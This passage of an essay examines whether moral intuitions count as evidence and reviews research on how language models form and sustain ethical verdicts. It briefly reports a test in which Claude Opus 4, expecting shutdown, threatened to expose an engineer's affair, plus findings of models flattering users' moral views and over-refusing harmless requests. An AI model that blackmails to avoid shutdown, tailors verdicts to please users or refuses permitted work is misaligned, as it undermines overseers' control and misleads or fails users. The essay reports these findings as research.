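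If one of the programmes really is the better choice, about a quarter of one group and three-quarters of the other chose wrongly. With groups of the same size, that is no better than tossing a coin. (If the programmes are equally good, nobody chose the worse one, but the wording still shouldn't have mattered.)

A constructivist can also check her intuitions against her own later, better-informed judgements, though she won't know whether she has thought for long enough.

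### Are intuitions like observations?

Cummins assumes that philosophers use intuitions as scientists use instruments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think of their work this way, treating verdicts on cases as observations that a good moral theory has to fit. Herok (2023) argues in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* that these philosophers misdescribe their own work.

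Herok distinguishes a claim that someone finds intuitive from the fact that she finds it intuitive. A philosopher who argues from the premise that it is wrong to keep sows in narrow stalls may find that premise intuitive, but on Herok's account she doesn't offer its intuitiveness as evidence that it is true. Similarly, he argues, philosophers rely on claims made by carbon-based life forms, but nobody thinks the carbon is part of the evidence.

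Herok also discusses Robert Nozick's imagined machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Many people's first impulse is to refuse to plug in. Herok accepts that this impulse is evidence against the psychological theory that people want only pleasure, but he denies that Nozick offers it as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters.

If Herok is right, ethicists don't use intuitions as evidence, so the objection that their intuitions haven't been calibrated doesn't apply. But a reader can still ask why she should believe the premise about sows. The philosopher may have an argument for it, and that argument will have premises too. If the philosopher can eventually say only that a premise seems true, it matters how often claims that seem true to her in this way are true. Herok is describing what philosophers offer as evidence in print, and he allows that they may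 privately believe some premises just because they find them intuitive.

The nurse's intuition is much more like an observation. If she feels uneasy about a signature, a colleague has a reason to delay the operation, even if neither of them can yet say what is wrong. Her unease is evidence that someone was pressured into signing, because she has had the feeling many times and has often checked whether it was right.

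### Biased communities and unfamiliar cases

Railton accepts that learned intuitions are only as good as the experience behind them, and everyone learns from an unrepresentative sample of one family in one part of one society. Implicit bias, or prejudice that affects automatic reactions, doesn't seem to be fully established until about the age of six. It tends to favour high-status groups, and children from a stigmatised group often acquire the same negative stereotypes of their own group as other children do. We would expect this if children were efficiently learning how their society ranks people, but it is hard to explain as loyalty to their own group.

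Railton is fairly hopeful about this, because people can unlearn what they learned from a poor sample. He cites evidence that prejudice falls when members of different groups work together for a common goal. But a person has to notice that her sample is poor, and the agreement of people around her may persuade her that it isn't. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments in which people treated consensus as evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone. That makes sense only if the people who agree have judged independently, and neighbours who all grew up with the same pig farms probably haven't.

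Greene thinks the problem is worst in disputes between groups, because each group trains its members to feel that their side is right. The farmer and the animal rights campaigner may both have plenty of experience and feedback, with most of the feedback coming from people who agree with them.

Intuitions fail in a different way in unfamiliar cases. Greene describes an experiment in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then let it eat until it no longer wants food and put it back. Under some conditions, it keeps pressing, because it has learned to feel good about pressing the lever without connecting this to what the lever delivers. Greene suspects that many moral intuitions similarly attach a feeling to a type of act. That would explain why pushing the man off the footbridge feels just as horrifying when a philosopher stipulates that it will save five lives. Greene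 used to suggest that this reaction was innate. He now thinks people mostly learn it, but he doesn't think that makes it more trustworthy in such a case.

He and Railton draw different lessons from Jonathan Haidt's story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use several kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people condemn them, and many struggle to say why. Railton replies that the reaction isn't stupid, because the pair were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. This is a sensible defence of the intuition that siblings shouldn't take such a risk, but it gives less support to anyone who thinks the act would be wrong even without any risk.

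Experts sometimes recognise that a case is new, which Klein regards as a mark of real expertise. He gives the example of doctors who realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar pattern and start to search deliberately for the diagnosis. The nurse might recognise such a case if a man with dementia cheerfully refused an operation that he had requested in writing five years earlier. She has met hundreds of patients whose relatives were pressing them to agree, but here the only pressure comes from the patient's own earlier request. She can ask him what he wants now, but his answer won't settle which of his two wishes the hospital should follow.

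## Do language models' ethical verdicts rest on evidence, on consistency, or on neither?

The nurse could describe the man with dementia to a chatbot and ask whether the hospital should operate. The chatbot would discuss his earlier wishes, his present wishes and his ability to decide, and would probably give a verdict. The language model behind it is a program that learned to write by predicting text, and it has no experience with patients. How seriously she should take the verdict depends on what the verdict is based on.

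### From human text to a verdict

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, points out that this material is messy and contradictory, and that a model with no further training absorbs its prejudices and falsehoods. But to predict a hospital memoir or an advice column well, a model must also learn a lot about how people judge one another. Lazar, a philosopher whose lab tests language models, thinks in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that some deep moral understanding comes from this stage. He also finds it puzzling that models learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad moral reasoning.

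Language models' ethical verdicts may rest partly on their later training. Developers show the model examples of good responses, then ask people to compare its answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers these raters will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Like Goldberg's formulas for clinicians, the reward model may reduce a tired rater's occasional errors, but it will keep any prejudice that most of the raters share. Moral advice, unlike the clinicians' judgments, also can't be checked against diagnoses.

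Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a document it calls a constitution. In the original method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle, and an AI system then compares answers in place of human raters. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a document that keeps a few absolute rules, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, but leaves much more to judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that handles real decisions with skill and sensitivity, including when people disagree about what is right. The constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects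 Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts anyway, since it learned from so much human text.

Claude's constitution doesn't commit it to a moral theory. Mossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, quotes the constitution's suggestion that Claude can try to have "calibrated uncertainty" across ethical positions, and complains that this is not firm enough. Such calibration is also hard to check. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can score a model's confidence in utilitarianism this way.

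Claude's constitution puts a principle of honesty above a common intuition. Many people think it is fine to pretend to love a disappointing gift, but Anthropic wants Claude to meet a substantially higher standard. Zvi approves of this in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. He thinks a blend of everyone's intuitions would be better than most alternatives, but not good enough when the stakes are high, because common intuition gets some things very wrong.

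OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Lazar regards OpenAI's approach as more legalistic than Anthropic's. In an experiment, he and his colleagues asked models to help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules in cases where helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests almost as often as requests they had good reason to refuse. xAI's Grok helped with many obviously harmful requests, while Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing the two kinds of request. Lazar suspects that the Model Spec encourages deference to authority, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause of the refusals.

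Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. This lets them test a verdict against other cases, as the dog owner did, but the reasoning isn't always a good guide to how a model reached its verdict. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review on the website of Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. The review also describes a 2023 experiment that counted models' answers to a standard set of moral questions as accurate if they matched the answers people had given. Step-by-step reasoning made models 4% less accurate, whereas asking them to imagine how the case might have been different made them 9–16% more accurate.

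### Whose experience is it?

Testimony is a kind of empirical input, and a model's training text contains an enormous amount of it. The model has learned from what a great many nurses, patients and relatives wrote. That could make it better informed than the nurse, who has sat with hundreds of patients, on factual matters such as how people with dementia react to surgery.

But other people chose what to write down, and a family quarrel over an operation makes a better story than a calmly signed consent form, so a model may learn more about quarrels. Text is also better evidence of which moral rules people follow than of whether those rules are right. The MINT Lab review cites research in which models trained mainly on English text expressed more individualistic moral beliefs, while models trained mainly on Chinese text put more weight on family and social cohesion. Like the nurse, a model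 trained mainly on English text might mistake deference for coercion when advising a family that makes medical decisions together.

The raters' feedback is quick and fairly clear, as Kahneman and Klein recommend, but it reflects what raters like. A rater who compares two replies about the man with dementia picks the one that seems wiser, without knowing which reply a hospital followed or whether the patient was glad afterwards. Like the verdicts that train a defence lawyer, her ratings mostly show what persuades people.

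During a conversation, the model usually has even less evidence. Its information about the man comes from what the nurse types, so if she forgets to mention that he becomes frightened whenever anyone says "hospital", the model can't detect that from his face. Its replies can include questions, but it rarely receives any report of how its advice turned out. Even if she reports the next day that he died, her message normally changes only that conversation and not the model's training.

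Training also does less than one might expect to make a model's verdicts consistent with each other. Raters compare two answers to the same question, so they don't check whether a model's verdict on a dog fits its verdict on a sow. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that Anthropic's original method checked answers against one randomly chosen principle at a time, so it had no step in which two principles could clash. A model may still become fairly consistent, because thoughtful people's writing is fairly consistent or because it checks for contradictions while reasoning. Models' verdicts rest mainly on other people's testimony, which developers have filtered by what raters and constitution writers approve of.

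### What a prepared case leaves out

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that most tests overstate language models' moral ability because they use problems that have already been simplified. They gave six models twelve short stories from earlier research and asked five questions about each: which features were morally relevant, how much each one mattered, why it mattered, what overall conclusion followed, and what else it would help to know. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about some of the stories. The researchers chose the best human answer for each story, and 590 other people judged which answer in a pair was better. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five questions, and on each question at least one model did better.

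For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve stories that no model could have seen in training. They removed morally loaded words and left the important facts among unimportant ones. They also collected answers from professional philosophers. The models lost their lead in identifying which features mattered morally. The percentages below, calculated from Kilov and colleagues' statistical estimates, are the chances that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

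| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the humans at weighing the features they found. No model was clearly better or worse than the humans at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion, so the models' difficulty seems to have been in noticing which features mattered.

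The gaps are modest, and each experiment used only twelve stories. The second set of stories was both new and cluttered, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The judges were members of the public, who may have been swayed by style. They rated the philosophers no higher than other people on any question, which could mean that philosophical training doesn't help, or that the judges didn't recognise what it added.

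Developers have since replaced all six models. Lazar, who worked on the experiments, now says that twelve stories were too few. His lab generated more than 4,000 new cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each, with and without distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat. Each model's two lists largely matched, although a very small model did badly. Lazar concludes that identifying what matters in a written case "basically seems solved", unless the test was too easy. But comparing a model's two lists is a consistency test, so a model that overlooked the same crucial fact in both versions would still produce matching lists.

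The writer of a test case has already done much of the empirical work in moral judgement, even if the story includes irrelevant details. The nurse noticed that a patient looked at his son before each answer. Writing "the patient kept looking at his son" already involves picking that glance out from everything else in the room, and writing "the patient's son was pressuring him" also involves drawing a conclusion from it. The reader of a test case also knows that the important facts are probably on the page. On the ward, the nurse may have to speak to the patient without his son to learn them.

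In the first experiment, four of the six models did better than the humans at identifying what further information would help. This is encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues had asked the models to identify it. A model that gives good advice about a signature only when asked what information is missing would be less useful to a nurse who hasn't noticed that any is missing.

Lazar agrees that anyone who has summarized a real situation in 500 words has done almost all of this work. His lab has therefore started testing models on first-person video and has labelled 190 clips. It has no human results to compare the models with yet, and he makes no definitive claims about how well they do.

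### Is training a search for reflective equilibrium?

Brophy thinks this kind of training resembles the philosophical method of wide reflective equilibrium. On his account, the raw training text corresponds to a person's first moral reactions. Ratings and hand-picked examples are like considered judgements, because somebody has filtered out some of the worst reactions. The model's settled habits of response correspond to principles, and the constitution and the model's knowledge of the world correspond to background theories. Developers then repeatedly look for conflicts and remove them.

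They find some of these conflicts by trying to make the model misbehave. In one 2025 test, Anthropic led Claude Opus 4 to expect that it would be shut down, and in some runs the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy compares this with finding a counterexample to a moral theory. But a philosopher who finds a counterexample has to decide whether to give up the theory or the verdict. Anthropic had no need to reconsider whether blackmail is wrong, so it had good reason to change the model and keep the principle.

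In harder cases, the principle may need changing, and Brophy's main complaint is that the method rarely allows for this. He wants people to review the constitution when a model's answers persistently conflict with it. Anthropic's new document shows that developers do rewrite their principles, but they do so between rounds of training, and they, rather than the model, do the reflecting. Brophy accepts this and adds that companies mostly want safe behaviour, sometimes to avoid a scandal, whereas reflective equilibrium is supposed to justify beliefs.

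Brophy also hopes that training of this kind could inherit some of the justification that philosophers claim for reflective equilibrium. This would require the background theories to have independent support, as Daniels proposed. A medical textbook has such support, but a constitution doesn't if its authors wrote it to fit the judgements they already held. Brophy lists constitutions both as background theories and as principles that such theories should test.

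### Learning to apply any principle

Bell and colleagues let whoever uses the model choose the principles. Their method, Reflect-Reasoning, trains a model to write a draft, criticise it against a list of principles, and revise it if necessary. They used five fairly small models and a pool of 125 principles, such as being friendly, that came from members of the public. Each training example included 8 to 15 of these, chosen at random, so that the models would learn how to apply principles and not just memorise a particular set.

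The models first learned the format from examples written largely by GPT-4.1. They then practised, and another AI model rewarded revisions that followed the principles better than the draft did. Bell and colleagues tested them on principles they had not seen, with a different AI model as judge:

- The judge preferred the trained models to untrained versions with the same principles in their instructions in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model.
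- It preferred them to untrained versions that went through explicit steps of criticism and revision in 66.8–86.9% of comparisons.

The advantage mostly carried over to medical and financial questions. Bell and colleagues also asked 162 people to check a sample of the comparisons. The majority preferred the trained model 85% of the time, while the AI judge preferred it 91% of the time, so the judge may have been slightly too generous. The people often disagreed, and an individual's choice matched the majority of the others only 52–73% of the time.

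These figures measure how well an answer fits the principles supplied, not whether the principles are any good. Bell and colleagues say this fit has no verifiable right answer. If the dog owner gave such a model a rule against cruelty only to companion animals, it might become better at explaining why the narrow stalls are acceptable. But when Bell and colleagues supplied principles that encouraged harm, the models still complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time, apparently because of their earlier safety training.

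Reflect-Reasoning also has no explicit way to specify which principle matters most. A hospital that asks for both honesty and kindness may get a thoughtful critique of a draft on each principle, but if the two conflict, the hospital's instructions don't settle which should give way, so the model has to choose.

### Cases with no single right answer

Any list of principles will eventually be applied to a case its writers never imagined. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith compares a model facing such a case to a philosopher who asks how a concept that works well in ordinary life applies to something strange. He works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf.

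Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. Even people who start with the same values may disagree if they refine their concepts differently. Suppose the dog owner and her sister both think it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor benefit. An experiment to develop a new heart valve offers a major benefit, so their principle doesn't cover it. One sister now decides that severe suffering is acceptable if the benefit outweighs it, and the other that nobody should suffer severely for somebody else's gain. Both principles rule out the narrow stalls and fit what the sisters said before, but they give opposite verdicts on the experiment if the valve would save enough lives.

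If neither sister is making a mistake, it makes no sense to ask which extension is accurate. People may still care a great deal which one an AI system adopts, because they want it to extend their concepts as they would on reflection. Carlsmith therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. He expects very capable systems to know how people would extend a concept, but he thinks getting the systems to extend it that way themselves will be harder.

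Progress will also be hard to measure. Someone who trains a model to make long-range forecasts can test it on shorter ones, but Carlsmith says that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. People may come to agree on a moral question and still be wrong. Carlsmith's claim is a little too pessimistic if the aim is only to do what people would endorse, because people can think about a verdict and then report whether they endorse it. Their reports are evidence, though not proof, of what they would say after more thought.

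Carlsmith's own example of manipulation shows how that evidence could fail. An advanced AI system may be able to predict that people will approve of its conduct if it's described one way and object if it's described another. The system can't settle whether it is manipulating them just by asking, because it would have to choose how to word the question. People also differ in how they reflect, so a developer has to decide whose reflection counts.

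Carlsmith allows that moral questions may have objective answers. If they do, a system that extends human concepts faithfully may also repeat human mistakes in new cases.

### Should AI inherit debunked values?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider the possibility that natural selection gave people some of their values without regard to moral truth. If it did, developers who train AI on human preferences may be passing on values that nobody is justified in holding. In their hypothetical example, people are biased against digital minds because our ancestors could cooperate with only certain kinds of partners. A system that learned to satisfy human preferences would share that bias, even if digital minds deserved better.

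Developers could instead aim at what people would prefer if they were rational and fully informed. This would remove the bias if people would give it up after learning where it came from, but some might not. Developers could also tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true. But choosing that instruction is itself a human moral judgement, so a debunking argument that discredits all human values discredits it too. Dale and Saad don't claim that such sweeping arguments succeed. They think even a controversial argument can reduce how confident we should be in a value, and so affect which values we should give to AI.

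Training models on people's ratings is unlikely to solve the problem. Dale and Saad say it would be foolhardy to base an important decision on how an ordinary adult responds to a debunking argument, and a model trained on ordinary adults' ratings would have no better guide. Experts disagree about these arguments too, so their ratings are unlikely to help either.

In the meantime, Dale and Saad would rather have AI change its values too little than too much. A bad response to a debunking argument could make almost any safe and powerful system dangerous, while a good response wouldn't by itself make a dangerous system safe. For instance, a system might correctly reject prejudice against other species as a kind of tribalism, and then reject loyalty to friends and family on the same grounds. Caution also has a drawback, since any animals we now treat wrongly would have to wait longer. Dale and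 Saad reply that people can correct most mistakes later if they avoid catastrophic ones, but a later correction doesn't help a sow that is in a stall today.

A sufficiently thoughtful system could also apply the debunking argument to its own values. Those values came from text that people happened to write and answers that raters happened to like, and neither process reliably selects for moral truth. Dale and Saad worry that if developers train AI to take debunking arguments seriously, it may come to question every value they have tried to give it. Withholding the arguments probably wouldn't prevent this, because a capable system could find them or work them out, and might then question why anyone had hidden them.

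Their own suggestion is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of the members agree. In a small version, one copy of GPT-4 might argue as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict duties and a third as a defender of common sense. Researchers could show them fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then ask them to vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the decision had to be unanimous, one vote against would be enough to block the killing.

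The idea depends on the members making different mistakes, but three copies of one model have all learned from the same text, whatever their instructions. If most of the people who wrote that text saw nothing wrong with how farmers keep pigs, a unanimous vote in favour of the stalls would be little evidence that they are acceptable.

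## How consistent are language models' ethical verdicts?

If the nurse described the man with dementia to a chatbot on Monday and again on Tuesday, she might get two different verdicts. The difference could be chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. She might also have phrased her question differently or mentioned his two wishes in another order, which shouldn't change the verdict. Or she might have remembered on Tuesday that hospitals frighten him, which could be a good reason for a different verdict.

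Researchers usually measure consistency by changing one feature of a case and counting how often a model's verdict changes. To interpret that count, they need to know how often the verdict would have changed anyway, and whether the feature was morally relevant. Most of the measurements from 2026 are weak on at least one of these points.

### Asking the same question again

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged every scenario three times in "thinking mode", which makes it reason before answering, and three times with thinking mode off or at its lowest setting. In either mode, a model's yes-or-no verdict varied across the three tries on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

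Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, got much less consistent answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 5 March 2026 he asked it 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley case, and 30% of its answers were yes. Nine days later he asked the same version the same question 100 times, and 14% were yes. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed something outside the model itself, such as its safety filters, but he couldn't confirm this. If he is right, users can't rely on the version number to tell whether the system they are consulting has changed.

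### Changing the wording

Madur also wrote ten scenarios in two versions each, with different words but the same meaning. With thinking on or off, every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs. Madur had expected more reversals. But with only ten pairs, a model that reversed its verdict on one pair in five would still have about a one in nine chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten.

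Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed in who the people were, for instance in their race, religion, age or criminal record. When the models answered without thinking, DeepSeek's verdicts differed between versions in three of the ten scenarios, GPT-5.5's and Qwen's in two, and Claude's and Gemini's in one. With thinking, every model's verdicts differed in just one. The apparent improvement for DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 and Qwen is only one or two scenarios each. The measure also counts every difference as an inconsistency, whether the verdict changes with someone's race, which is hard to defend, or with their criminal record, which is relevant to some decisions.

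### Changing the question

Himmelreich checked a 2025 claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that OpenAI's reasoning models are more utilitarian than its other models. They had asked "Should I pull the lever?" and a matching question about pushing the man off the footbridge. He put their questions to four models, then asked again with "Is it morally permissible to" in place of "Should I". The table gives the share of yes answers in each set of 100 requests.

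| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: "Is it permissible?" | Pushing: "Should I?" | Pushing: "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

GPT-4o answered no to the first question in just 17% of its replies and refused or gave no clear answer in another 69%, so anyone who had asked only that question might have wrongly concluded that it opposes pulling the lever. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice triggered GPT-4o's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered yes every time when he described the case in full instead of opening with "You know the Trolley Problem", and by his account that version still asked "Should I".

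Whether an act is permissible and whether someone should do it are different questions, although Himmelreich treats his rewordings as equivalent. It is permissible for the dog owner to get a tattoo, but it doesn't follow that she should. So GPT-4o-mini didn't contradict itself when it answered that pushing the man is permissible and that the user shouldn't do it. A utilitarian couldn't give both answers, since on that theory a person should do whatever has the best results. The two answers are therefore good evidence that the model doesn't apply utilitarianism consistently.

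GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score on the lever, but it kept answering "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so the score overstates how consistent its verdicts are.

### Changing the conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half from daily life and half about choices an AI agent might face. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each dilemma had one reason for acting and one against. The simulated user gave the two reasons in either order, and either together or in separate messages, as people seeking advice usually do. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each final answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Its ratings exactly matched those of human checkers 86% of the time.

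Reversing the order of the reasons changed between 13% and 22% of judgements, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of a single message changed between 10% and 24%. The later reason counted for more when the reasons came in separate messages, but their order made no significant difference to a model's average rating when they came in the same message.

Some of these changes must be random. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, and some variation remains even at the setting they used, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the 13% to 22% is due to order.

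Order may also carry information in a real conversation. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a user might hold back a consideration in order to persuade. Suppose the nurse mentions the man's written request, reads the chatbot's reply and then objects that he is refusing now. She seems to be saying that his refusal matters more. Her emphasis gives the model a reason to discuss the refusal at greater length, but it doesn't change what the hospital owes the patient.

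In another set of conversations, the user said early on what she thought she should do. The final ratings of GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards her view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude's showed no significant shift. In individual cases the shift reached 75% of the scale. These percentages measure distance along a scale, so they aren't comparable with the share of judgements that changed with order. According to an AI judge, models also wrote more justifications for the user's preferred choice after she had stated it, including language meant to let her act with a "clear conscience". Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict. A user who asks for those reasons to check the verdict may find them convincing because they suit her.

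The models ignored small talk about the weather but responded to new facts that mattered. For example, a model might advise a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest would reply that she had no internet and was leaving in two hours. In everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the final rating by up to 0.66. Claude's ratings moved least, and in the dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons in favour of acting moved them by only 0.15. This could be stubbornness or good judgement, since another model had written the new reasons and nobody had checked whether those in favour were as strong as those against.

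*TrolleyBench* also uses follow-up questions that clarify a dilemma or contradict the model's answer. It describes the consistency of DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small-32B, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini as "middling". A clarification can add a relevant fact, so changing an answer in response isn't always a failure.

### Changing who tells the story

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 of these stories and had an AI model rewrite each in eleven ways. Four other models then chose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, everyone was, no one was, or there wasn't enough information.

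Some rewrites made a trivial edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two changed the point of view, one by retelling the story in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang. The last column below gives the share of stories on which a model gave different verdicts when it judged the unchanged original three times.

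| Model | Trivial edit | Persuasive remark | Point of view | Varied on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts about as often as chance does, but their comparison slightly understates the edits' effect. They measured chance by how often three verdicts on the unchanged story disagreed. For each edit, they checked only whether one new verdict differed from the model's most common verdict on the original, which gives fewer chances for a difference. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a story, a single repeat will differ from its usual verdict only one-third to two-thirds as often as a set of three will disagree. On average, repeating an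 unchanged story would then change about 3% to 6% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for the trivial edits, so the edits probably have a slight effect.

Point of view clearly affects the verdicts more than chance does, but it is harder to say whether it should. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. But the slang-free version ends with "Am I at fault?", which is a different question from whether the narrator is an asshole. A man can be right to refuse his brother a loan and still be an asshole in how he refuses. The third-person version replaces the account of someone involved with one that sounds neutral, so a reader has less reason to suspect that it leaves something out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewrites can subtly change how deliberate an act seems, which may be morally relevant.

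Persuasive remarks can also change the models' verdicts. In one story, a man tries to nudge his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Most of the four models blamed nobody. When a rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him. His opinion can't change what he did, though it may be weak evidence of how overbearing he was. Across all the stories, remarks like this made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, so sycophancy can't be the only reason their verdicts changed.

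The format of the request also had a large effect. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 23% of verdicts changed on a sample of 100 of the original stories. When they gave the story with no instructions, 55% changed, and the models often offered sympathy and practical advice without blaming anyone. Some of the changes in that 55% may come from how the free replies were sorted into the five verdicts. A second model did the sorting, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

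### Keeping to one ethical theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78%, the highest figure. To test whether a model applies a single ethical theory consistently, they wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three theories: deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism, and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). The prompts used each theory's language, such as talk of duties, without naming the theory.

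Researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards. Each model gave three answers for each scenario and theory, making three pairs. AI agents and human annotators translated each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. Some contradictions are easy to spot in this notation. For example, if a city must spread its library funds evenly, favouring the busiest branches can't also be permissible.

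The 78% figure represents seven of nine pairs, for one scenario under one theory. Across all models, scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18%.

Even that figure is doubtful, because the prompts weren't equivalent. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child can lie to comfort her or tell her the truth. One prompt includes the objection that lying violates a universal duty, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Another includes the objection that telling her the truth puts a rule before her welfare, followed by the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent adviser should usually give opposite answers.

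In one of the two prompts for the utilitarian library example, funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. In the other, an even split would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should change her verdict when the consequences change.

The translation created some of the conflicts. Llama called funding the rural branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translators turned this into a strict obligation, which made its later, cautious defence of the busy branches look like a contradiction. In the dementia case, Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. These statements can both be true, but Nokhiz and colleagues counted them as inconsistent because they "do not completely align".

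Some of the other contradictions may be genuine. But a translation that adds an obligation missing from the original can make almost any hesitant answer look contradictory, and these small models gave many hesitant answers.

### Why the figures differ

The models differ in size and age, but the choice of cases probably matters more. With thinking mode off, all five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small push might change a verdict. Suppose a model reverses itself on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. A test with 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones would give a reversal rate of about 8%, and a test with only hard cases would give 30%.

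With the Reddit stories, a model was more likely to change its verdict on a rewritten version if its verdicts also varied on the unchanged story. An average over many stories can therefore hide that a model is least consistent on the cases where people most need advice.

Madur found some evidence that thinking increases agreement between models on hard cases. Across 21 scenarios that had divided the models, an average of 5.4 out of 10 possible pairs agreed without thinking and 6.7 agreed with it. But Madur had chosen these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so some rise was likely on any second measurement. Agreement fell on four scenarios where the models had been unanimous.

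Measured consistency also depends on the number of available answers, because a model choosing among five verdicts can change its answer in more ways than one choosing between yes and no. In the Reddit experiment, 42% of the changes didn't affect whether the narrator was to blame. A change from "no one was at fault" to "the other person was at fault", for example, counts as much as a change from clearing the narrator to blaming them.

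A better experiment would repeat the unchanged case many times to separate chance from the other causes of inconsistent verdicts. It would also ask people who hadn't seen the model's answers whether the two versions were morally alike. Like the study by Tennant and colleagues, it would include changes that ought to make a difference, because otherwise a model that answered no to everything would get a perfect score. Chance is the easiest of these to measure, while moral likeness is harder to settle because a farmer and an animal rights campaigner, for example, might never agree on whether swapping a dog for a pig matters.

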